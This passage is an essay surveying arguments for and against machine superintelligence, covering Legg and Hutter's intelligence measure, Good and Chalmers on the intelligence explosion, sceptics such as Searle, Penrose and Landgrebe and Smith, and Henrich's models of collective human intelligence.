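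Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the intelligence of the agent π. The agent π is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but if the coins were biased, a good agent would notice and change its guess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.

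K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Because the test gives simple environments more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on it.

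The weighting strongly favours generalists. Suppose a specialist earns the maximum reward in a single game whose shortest program is 20 bits long, and nothing anywhere else. It scores 1/2²⁰, or about one millionth. A crude learner that earns a tenth of the maximum in one 5-bit environment scores 0.1/32, over three thousand times as much. Real programs would be longer, but the arithmetic is the same. This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low intelligence score.

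The formula also gives most of its weight to environments much simpler than those people care about, and Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a human would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Program length also depends somewhat on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be small for highly intelligent machines but admit they have no elegant solution.

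Nobody can calculate a score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical test that comes close. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, would get the highest possible score. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

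The restriction to environments that a computer could simulate is less severe than it sounds because, as Legg and Hutter point out, no law of standard physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer could solve the same problems given enough time. If Legg and Hutter are right about physics, that also supports the claim that brain emulation is possible in principle.

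The formula scores a single agent, which is its most important feature for the question of where intelligence resides. Other people, with their books, tools and institutions, count only if they form part of some environment. An environment that contains a society presumably needs a much longer program than a coin game, so it contributes almost nothing to the total. A surgeon whose skill depends on a hospital would take nearly the whole test without one. An examiner could treat the entire hospital as the agent, since π can be anything that turns a history into actions, but the score would then be the hospital's and would not show how the ability is distributed among its staff.

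### The arguments of Good and Chalmers

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who made it, so it could design something better than itself, and its successor could do the same. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes today's leading systems quite well. But he was wrong about the date. In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought it more probable than not that the machine would exist within the twentieth century.

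Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, and Chalmers ends his quotation there. The full sentence, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's argument has a gap because it compares the machine with individual people, whereas thousands of people design a modern computer together, using tools that others have made. A machine could surpass every one of them and still be a worse designer than all of them combined, in which case it might be unable to improve on itself. Defenders can answer that many such machines would soon work together, but this is an additional assumption.

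Chalmers made the argument more explicit. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than any person's, and "AI++" for intelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
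4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument also has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war or a decision to hold back. Altman's proposed limit on how far AI may exceed people would be a defeater, so it is compatible with the argument. Chalmers considers a lack of will the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed this at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not prevent such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first.

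For the first premise, Chalmers relies partly on brain emulation and partly on evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. This argument is suggestive, but Chalmers acknowledges that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Our existence can't rule that out, because any intelligent observers would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rare such planets were. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

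The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. He expects machine learning to be extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. This is plausible, but less so for a system that learns mainly by imitating human writing, because more writing may not make it more intelligent than the writers.

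For the third premise, Chalmers supposes that each machine creates a successor significantly more intelligent than itself. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the designers who started the series. The gains stay at 10% only if increases in intelligence always bring proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis needs to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Chalmers supports it by comparing Turing with an average person, but Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing.

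"Proportionate" also has no clear meaning until somebody chooses a scale. On Legg and Hutter's scale, no agent can score more than 1, because the weights add up to at most 1. If a person scored above 0.01, no machine could be a hundred times as intelligent as that person. A small rise in the score might still greatly increase what a machine can do, so this does not refute Chalmers. But he concedes that an argument that succeeds on one measure will fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first, and he asks only for a measure that fits our intuitions reasonably well.

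He also shows that the argument does not need general intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with still more, and a second ability that people care about and that increases with the first. Programming might be the first and some kind of scientific reasoning the second. This version avoids doubts about whether general intelligence is a coherent concept, but whether the two abilities increase together becomes a separate factual question. For example, machines might keep getting better at writing software without getting much better at settling wars.

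### What digital systems have that brains lack

The most obvious advantage computers have over brains is speed. Good expected computer circuits to pulse about a million times as fast as the brain's. His figure now looks low, since processors run at billions of cycles a second and neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. But he thought a fast processor would not be enough, because the machine would also have to perform a vast number of operations in parallel, as the brain does.

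Chalmers, following earlier writers, describes how faster computers could speed up their own improvement. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and machines of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. This is hyperbolic growth, and physical limits would end it. Long before that, the machines might have to wait for something that does not speed up with them, such as the construction of a chip factory. Chalmers does not count greater speed as greater intelligence, but notes that a large increase in speed could have some of the same effects.

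Other advantages follow from universality. A computer's program is a pattern in its memory, so copying the pattern copies the ability. Training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first, whereas a second copy of a program is ready almost at once. If a program did research as well as one person, a thousand copies running ten times as fast would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year, although the copies might all make the same mistakes. They could also share a memory, so the rest could use what one had learned without years of teaching. Even Thorstad agrees that artificial agents excel at maintaining large stocks of knowledge.

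Programs can also be edited directly. Turing expected a machine would soon help write its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its own structure. Direct editing is easier with programs people have written than with neural networks. Engineers can read every number in a trained network, but they often cannot tell which numbers to change, so they usually have to retrain it instead.

Digital systems have these advantages, but other kinds of artificial mind might not. If Penrose were right that thinking depends on delicate quantum states, engineers might be able to build an artificial mind but not copy it exactly, because it is impossible to make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state.

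### Three claims about machine minds

Someone who says that a computer could think may mean that it could behave intelligently, that it could do so by the brain's methods, or that it would understand what it was doing or be conscious.

Deep Blue satisfied the first claim within chess but not the second, because it relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". A successful brain emulation would satisfy both claims. It would satisfy the third only if two systems with the same detailed causal organisation have the same conscious experiences, a further principle that Chalmers defends.

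The philosopher John Searle denies the third claim, arguing that a program could give all the right answers in Chinese without understanding a word. Ned Block described a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, yet seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and reply that they do not care how an agent gets its results. Their measure takes understanding into account only if it improves performance, since otherwise it is irrelevant to their purpose. This is disputable as an account of what "intelligence" means in ordinary speech, since many people would refuse to call Block's table intelligent. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining intelligence, for his argument, solely in terms of behaviour.

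He is entitled to do so because an intelligence explosion requires only that the first claim be true. A proof by a simulated mathematician would be a real proof, even though, as Searle observes, a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Likewise, a better learning algorithm would work equally well whether or not its designer understood it in Searle's sense. The second claim matters indirectly, because if the brain's methods turned out to be the only ones that work, engineers would have to discover them first.

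The third claim matters more for Kurzweil than for Good. Kurzweil hopes that people will extend their minds into machines, and few would want to if the machine part felt nothing. Good's machines could far surpass human intelligence without having any experiences. To rule out an intelligence explosion on philosophical grounds, a critic therefore has to identify an ability that designing better machines requires and that no computer can have.

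## The case that minds do not work like computers

Critics of computationalism have claimed that several abilities are beyond any computer, including intuitive skill, mathematical insight and ordinary conversation. However, some of their best-known arguments concern only how people think or whether machines understand anything.

### Skill without rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI in 1965, when most programs worked by applying explicit rules to explicit facts. He argued that skilled people do not work this way. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed, as instructed, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and could not state a rule that covers every case. Know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. Dreyfus thought adding more rules would not help, because a person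 also has to judge which rules and facts matter in a given situation, and any rules for that judgement would need further rules. He concluded that such programs would never match human experts.

Turing had answered part of this in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body responds to a pinch, for example. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour. The same is true of a neural network. Engineers show it many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections until its outputs improve. The computer follows exact rules of arithmetic, but nobody writes a rule for when to change gear, and it may be impossible to find one in the finished network.

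In 1992 Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escape his argument about rules, though he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they shared human bodies and needs. His argument about rules was a good one against most of the programs he first had in mind. Chess was an exception, since a program that relied on rules and search beat him in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. His account has survived very well as a description of human expertise, and the success of networks supports it a little. Engineers made slow progress in getting programs to recognise objects in photographs while they decided by hand what the programs should look for, and much faster progress once networks learned this from examples.

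### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's argument, published in 1980, concerns only understanding. An English speaker who cannot read Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the characters it lists in reply, and passes back answers that fluent readers find perfect, although he has no idea what the questions or answers mean. Searle draws his general conclusion from three premises: a program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form, thoughts are about things, and handling symbols by their form is not enough to make them about anything. If these are true, running a program can never be enough for having a mind. This applies to neural networks too, because the man could do a network's arithmetic by hand.

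The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply say that two minds would then share one head, and that one could understand Chinese even if the other did not. This looks like a stalemate, because neither side has a test for understanding that the other accepts. Our intuitions about the room may also be unreliable, because nobody could do what the man is imagined doing. A language model with 500 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly a trillion steps of arithmetic for each word, so a man doing one step a second would take over 30,000 years to produce a single word.

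Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so no achievement of AI can refute him, but his argument also gives no reason to expect a limit on what machines can do. Some critics argue for such a limit from similar premises. Braga and Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, argue that a computer has no sense of self and so can never match human imagination, intuition, judgement or humour, though they admit that they chose their list of traits subjectively. Their conclusion follows only if a machine needs an inner life to do well at these things, which is the point in dispute. They also expect that AI guided by people will always be more productive than an AGI working alone, but in chess, at least, a person who overrules a leading program now usually makes the play worse.

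### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later Penrose tried to show that machines cannot match human mathematicians. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and a computer that prints only what it can prove is equivalent to such a system. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that G is false, because F can check its own proofs, and so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. Because a mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, Lucas and Penrose inferred that no such system is equivalent to a human mathematician.

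The flaw is that the mathematician has seen only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. This is not hard for simple systems, but a system that captured everything a mathematician could ever prove would be extremely complicated, and people might not know whether it was consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, worked for years on a system in which Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction. If human reasoning amounts to a formal system, Gödel's limit applies to people too. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies the limit to language models, concedes this.

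This objection concerns what machines can do. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, and groups this one with claims that no ordinary computer could reach the human level. Even if the objection worked, the limit might matter little, since a machine could outdo every living mathematician on ordinary problems and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence, G. The forum post *Paradigms for computation* considers it too early to declare Lucas and Penrose empirically wrong but thinks "the writing is pretty clearly on the wall". Now that AI has solved long-standing problems in mathematics, few people could still expect Gödel's theorem to hold machines back in practice. Penrose's idea that the brain uses physics no computer can reproduce might still be true, but the Gödel argument gives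 no good reason to believe it.

### Bodies and surroundings

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers suggested building the first advanced AI systems inside a sealed simulated world, so that people could study them before deciding whether to let them out. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen replied in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that nothing very intelligent could develop there. He argued that intelligence comes from a rich and rapid exchange with the world, in which an agent acts, perceives the results and corrects itself, and that a closed system has no such exchange. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people and machines, which he called the Global Brain.

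DeepMind's AlphaZero appears to be a counterexample, because it became superhuman at Go in 2017 by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. But the rules of Go describe the game completely, and nobody has a comparable description of a hospital or a street. Language models are a harder case for Heylighen, because they learn mainly from text and have no bodies. They can still give sound advice about wet floors because people have slipped on them and written about it. Developers also let models run programs, use tools and learn from the results. These systems are therefore not closed, so Heylighen could be right about brains in vats without this limiting the AI that people actually build. His argument does count against the idea that a machine could reach superintelligence by thinking in isolation, since it would still have to wait for evidence from the outside world.

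Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, denies that even a robot with cameras and wheels is embodied, because he takes embodiment to be "a history of relations with an environment" that develops through natural selection. As a definition, this excludes robots whatever they can do. To show that robots must lack some ability, he would also need to argue that only evolution could produce the relevant structure, since a machine's behaviour depends on how it is built now, however it came to be built that way. The claim is more plausible about values. Organisms care about their own survival because those that did not care died out, and a robot has no such past. Bruiger adds that scientists can never prove a model of anything natural to be complete, so they cannot reasonably assume that they could simulate a brain perfectly, but he recognises that the important question is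 whether they could simulate it well enough.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, answer that question with a firm no. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a book from 2022, maintain that AGI is "for mathematical reasons impossible". Smith's colleague Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of the first edition in detail. Its main steps are these:

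1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematics can provide such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible, and with it the singularity.

The fourth step rests partly on two properties of complex systems. They are non-Markovian, which means that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. A remark at dinner may be an insult only because of a quarrel ten years earlier. They are also non-ergodic, which means that an average over many histories can be very misleading about any one of them. Suppose many people repeatedly stake all their money on a fair coin that adds 50% for heads and removes 40% for tails. The average over all the players rises by 5% a round,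 but one head and one tail turn $100 into $90, so a typical player steadily loses. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the original stake, while a typical player has about 0.5% of that stake left. If conversations are like this, statistics about past ones are a poor guide to the next, and in the words of the book that Rapaport quotes, "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

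Rapaport replies that the argument proves less than the book claims. A problem beyond current mathematics may still be solvable. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but the book contains no comparable impossibility proof about complex systems. Its wording is often more cautious than a claim of impossibility, as when it refers to "any existing form of mathematics". In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus. Such a revolution may be unlikely, but people living a few thousand years before the invention of calculus could not have imagined calculus.

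The second and third steps seem to me even weaker. The book holds that approximations fail because their errors grow exponentially. An error of one part in a million that doubles every day is as large as the quantity itself after twenty days, which is why nobody can forecast next month's weather. But a simulation that gets the date of a storm wrong may still produce realistic storms. Similarly, an artificial mind does not have to predict what a particular person will say next. As Rapaport observes, it only has to fall within the range of human ability, and people get by with incomplete models of the world. Engineers also do not need to predict what a system will do to build it. They have built many large language models without being able to work out in advance what the models will write.

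In October, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) answered two newer replies in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. The first is theoretical. It draws on proofs that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes, and on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. The approximation proofs are indeed weaker than they sound, because they show that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The second reply cites rising scores on standard tests. Landgrebe and Smith object that many of these tests are badly constructed, that test material has leaked into training data, and that developers optimise for the scores. Their objection is fair, but there is also evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks.

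Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, treated dialogue as a necessary condition of AGI and predicted that machine-learning models "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue" except in highly restricted contexts. That prediction has failed. General-purpose chatbots now talk to hundreds of millions of people about whatever those people choose, though they still misread some conversations, as people do. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

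Driving tests the argument in the physical world. Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, and they deny that anyone can achieve it where complex systems are involved. Rapaport thought the right standard was whether driverless cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and he expected that they might also have new kinds of accidents. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these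 incidents. Landgrebe and Smith would expect a machine to fail in exactly these kinds of unusual situations. But cars can make such mistakes and still be much safer than human drivers, and they reached that level without a mathematical proof. Driving is only one physical skill, so this does not show that machines can acquire all the others.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) also argue, in *Why machines do not understand*, that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model these mathematically. No driving record could refute this claim, and it could be true, but their reason again assumes that engineers can produce only what they can model. Evolution produced both without a model, and engineers who train networks often get abilities they did not design.

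### A proof about learning

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, with Guest and other colleagues, accepts for the sake of argument that thinking is computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they argue that it is still practically impossible to obtain a human-like mind by learning from data, and they offer a proof.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method, present or future, and is looking for a program A no longer than some limit K. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia succeeds if, over the situations in her data,

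Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the maximum length, in bits, of a situation's description. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, it is 5%. The program has to beat this by ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method needs only a small chance of finding such a program, with the same limit on how fast that chance may shrink.

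According to the Ingenia theorem, this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of n. With n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe at a billion steps a second. Like most results of this type, the theorem depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption that certain problems have no efficient solution.

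The proof works by contradiction. It starts from an artificial problem in which somebody receives sample questions with yes-or-no answers and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly, or no short program does appreciably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that determining which is true is intractable. Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could give it the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best program beat guessing, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. This would solve the problem efficiently, contradicting Hirahara's result, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

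van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like in casual tests but is "wrong in exponentially many situations". They also reject the idea of building a mind one ability at a time. If engineers could efficiently build the parts and put them together, they would have solved the intractable problem after all.

The proof has a serious gap, which Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. It requires a method that would learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate, including data that have nothing to do with people. Computer scientists have known for decades that no efficient method can do this. Any such method would fail, for example, on data scrambled by a cryptographic function designed to hide every pattern. Human behaviour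 is far more orderly. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. The theorem would apply to Ingenia only if human behaviour were among the unlearnable cases, which the proof does not establish.

Guerzhoy supports the point by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning would then show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would also show that no computer can learn the trivial task of telling bright pictures from dark ones.

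A defender of the proof could reply that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the working on paper, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, nobody could learn the task, but this is not an interesting limit on machines. He does not claim to have proved that AGI is possible. Somebody might repair the proof by defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn, but they would also have to consider inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to favour some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn well from photographs because their structure suits photographs, and children presumably learn human behaviour quickly because evolution has shaped their brains for the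 task. Nobody has shown that machines cannot have a suitable bias too.

The theorem also gives no figure for how complex a situation must be before learning fails. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory therefore sets no practical bounds on AI, because its results mainly describe how deterministic, fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit. This is slightly unfair to van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem also covers methods that use chance and seldom succeed, but the main complaint is justified. Writing is human behaviour, and language models learn it from samples. If 100 words out of a vocabulary of 50,000 would be natural at some point in a sentence, a word chosen at random would be natural 0.2% of the time. A chatbot can write thousands of words with hardly an unnatural one, so it far exceeds Ingenia's low bar in situations complicated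 enough to matter. One can insist that it would fail in much more complex situations, but the theorem does not establish whether people ever face them.

The paper's warning about cognitive science does not depend on the theorem. It is directed at what the paper calls makeism, the belief that building something that behaves like a mind is enough to explain minds. A computer can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, or by inserting each item where it belongs. Both methods produce the same list, so someone who saw only the result could not tell which one the computer had used. Similarly, a chatbot that writes like a person may work quite differently from one, so psychologists who use it in place of human subjects could draw the wrong conclusions about people.

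## The case that human intelligence belongs to groups

Psychologists and anthropologists have argued for about a century that people are clever mainly because they learn from one another. Chip designers, for example, rely on arithmetic, writing and the transistor, which none of them could have invented alone in one lifetime. If this argument is right, comparing a computer with a single brain leaves out much of what makes the brain capable. In P2P Foundation's *A cultural intelligence critique of Kurzweil and Lanier*, the philosopher Pierre Lévy says that Kurzweil almost completely ignores cultural and social evolution. This criticism is a little unfair, because Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is about tools accumulating from one stage to the next, but he does estimate human intelligence by counting the operations of one brain at a time.

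### Learning from other people

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1920s and 1930s that children first exercise the higher mental abilities with other people and only later on their own. A child who cannot finish a jigsaw puzzle alone may manage it when her father asks where the corner pieces go, and some months later she asks herself the same question. Vygotsky therefore wanted to measure what children can do with help. In his example, two children working alone on an ordinary test both perform at the level of an eight-year-old, but with hints one reaches the level of a nine-year-old and the other that of a twelve-year-old.

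The American psychologist Michael Tomasello explained how such learning builds up over generations. People copy techniques faithfully enough that an improvement usually survives until somebody adds the next one. He called this the cultural ratchet, after the device that lets a wheel turn only one way. It produces cumulative culture, which is knowledge beyond what any one person could invent. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, for example to crack nuts with stones, but there is little sign that their techniques improve in this way.

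People can be helpless without the right culture. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in Australia, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had learned to eat the local nardoo fern, but apparently not how to prepare it to remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses such cases to argue that human brains are not good enough to work out how to live in most places. He calls a population that shares and recombines what its members know a "collective brain".

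In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues tested whether young children are generally cleverer than apes or mainly better at learning from others. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right and orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing hand, the children got about 74% right and the apes only 33 to 36%. The comparison is not entirely fair to the apes, because a human always did the demonstrating and pointing. But the children did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks, and human adults reason about physical things far better than chimpanzees do, so people must acquire most of that advantage after the age of two, whether from culture or from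 a brain that matures slowly.

### Individual minds and group minds

These findings support a weak version of the thesis, that individual minds develop through society. Once a child has learned long division, the ability is hers, and she can use it on a desert island. A stronger version is that intelligence belongs to the group itself.

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins gave the best-known example of the strong version in his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*, a study of navigation on a US Navy ship. Near land, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight landmarks and report their bearings by telephone. A third sailor writes the bearings down, and a fourth draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. The team finds the position every few minutes, although no member does the whole calculation.

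Once, as the ship was entering harbour, its main compass failed. For each landmark, the team now had to add the bearing relative to the ship, the reading of a magnetic compass and two corrections. Under pressure, the sailors tried several ways of dividing up the arithmetic and settled on an efficient one that nobody had designed. Hutchins took this as evidence that a team can solve a problem about its own organisation before any of its members understands the solution.

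Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take the strong position that "our intelligence is already a collective property, not an individual one". Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. They infer that the system was more intelligent than the scribe, and that the usual picture of the singularity, one enormous mind improving itself, is almost certainly wrong.

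Both examples show that a group can do something that no member does or understands, but not that a single agent would be unable to do it. When Hutchins's ship was far from land and had more time between position fixes, one sailor did the whole job. The navy used a team near the coast because the work had to be done quickly. A fast enough machine might not need the team, so anyone who uses the strong version against the singularity must also argue that groups have some abilities that no single system could have.

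### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) makes the idea of a collective brain more precise with a mathematical model. In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most end up less skilled than the expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Their skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The most common skill level falls short of the expert's by α, and β measures how widely the levels vary.

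If skill in the older generation varies in the same way, the best of N people exceeds the average by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Everyone copies that person, so the average would rise by β ln N if copying were perfect. In fact the average copy is worse than the expert by α − 0.577β. (The 0.577 appears because the long tail pulls the average above the most common result.) The average skill therefore changes in each generation by

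Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill survives if this is at least zero, which requires

N ≥ e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill is hard to keep if α is large compared with β. A population needs about 4,550 learners to keep a skill when α/β is 9, but only about 620 when α/β is 7. If a disaster reduces a population with both skills from 5,000 learners to 800, the harder skill declines by 1.74β per generation, while the easier one still improves by 0.26β. A population could therefore lose its most difficult crafts while refining its simpler ones, although its members are no less intelligent than before.

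The benefit of a larger population grows slowly in this model because N appears inside a logarithm. Doubling the population adds 0.69β to the change per generation, however large the population already is. Raising α/β by one multiplies the number of learners required by 2.7.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that people do not learn the way the model assumes. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, the link between population and skill disappears. Henrich had already considered a case in which learners sometimes copy the expert and otherwise copy their parents. Mixing the two slows every change but leaves the critical population the same.

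In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, their reply later that year, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues add that the field studies fit a mixture of learning from parents and from others better than learning from parents alone. Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men also learn from great elephant hunters. Henrich's side has the better argument here, since the link requires only that some people sometimes look for a better teacher.

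It is harder to estimate α and β for any prehistoric craft, and without them one can explain almost any loss by supposing that the skill was difficult enough. Henrich and colleagues cite a researcher who tried to measure them by studying women in Tonga learning a weaving technique. By his estimates, the skill could plausibly be lost if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had in fact lost the technique after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

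### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania's history. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimated that about 800 of them could learn any one craft, after leaving out children and older people and allowing for the different work men and women did. Tasmanians used some two dozen kinds of tool, whereas Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears.

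Archaeologists have found signs of a decline in Tasmanian toolmaking. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 seven thousand years ago and by 15 to 1 four thousand years ago, and bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer, which the model allows for easier skills. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they were no longer worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich answers that people in Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place and used bows, seal nets, sewn capes and proper canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in touch with the mainland.

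Vaesen and colleagues reply that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building bark canoes and mining ochre, all of which were harder. If a shrinking pool of learners had caused the loss, the harder skills should have gone first.

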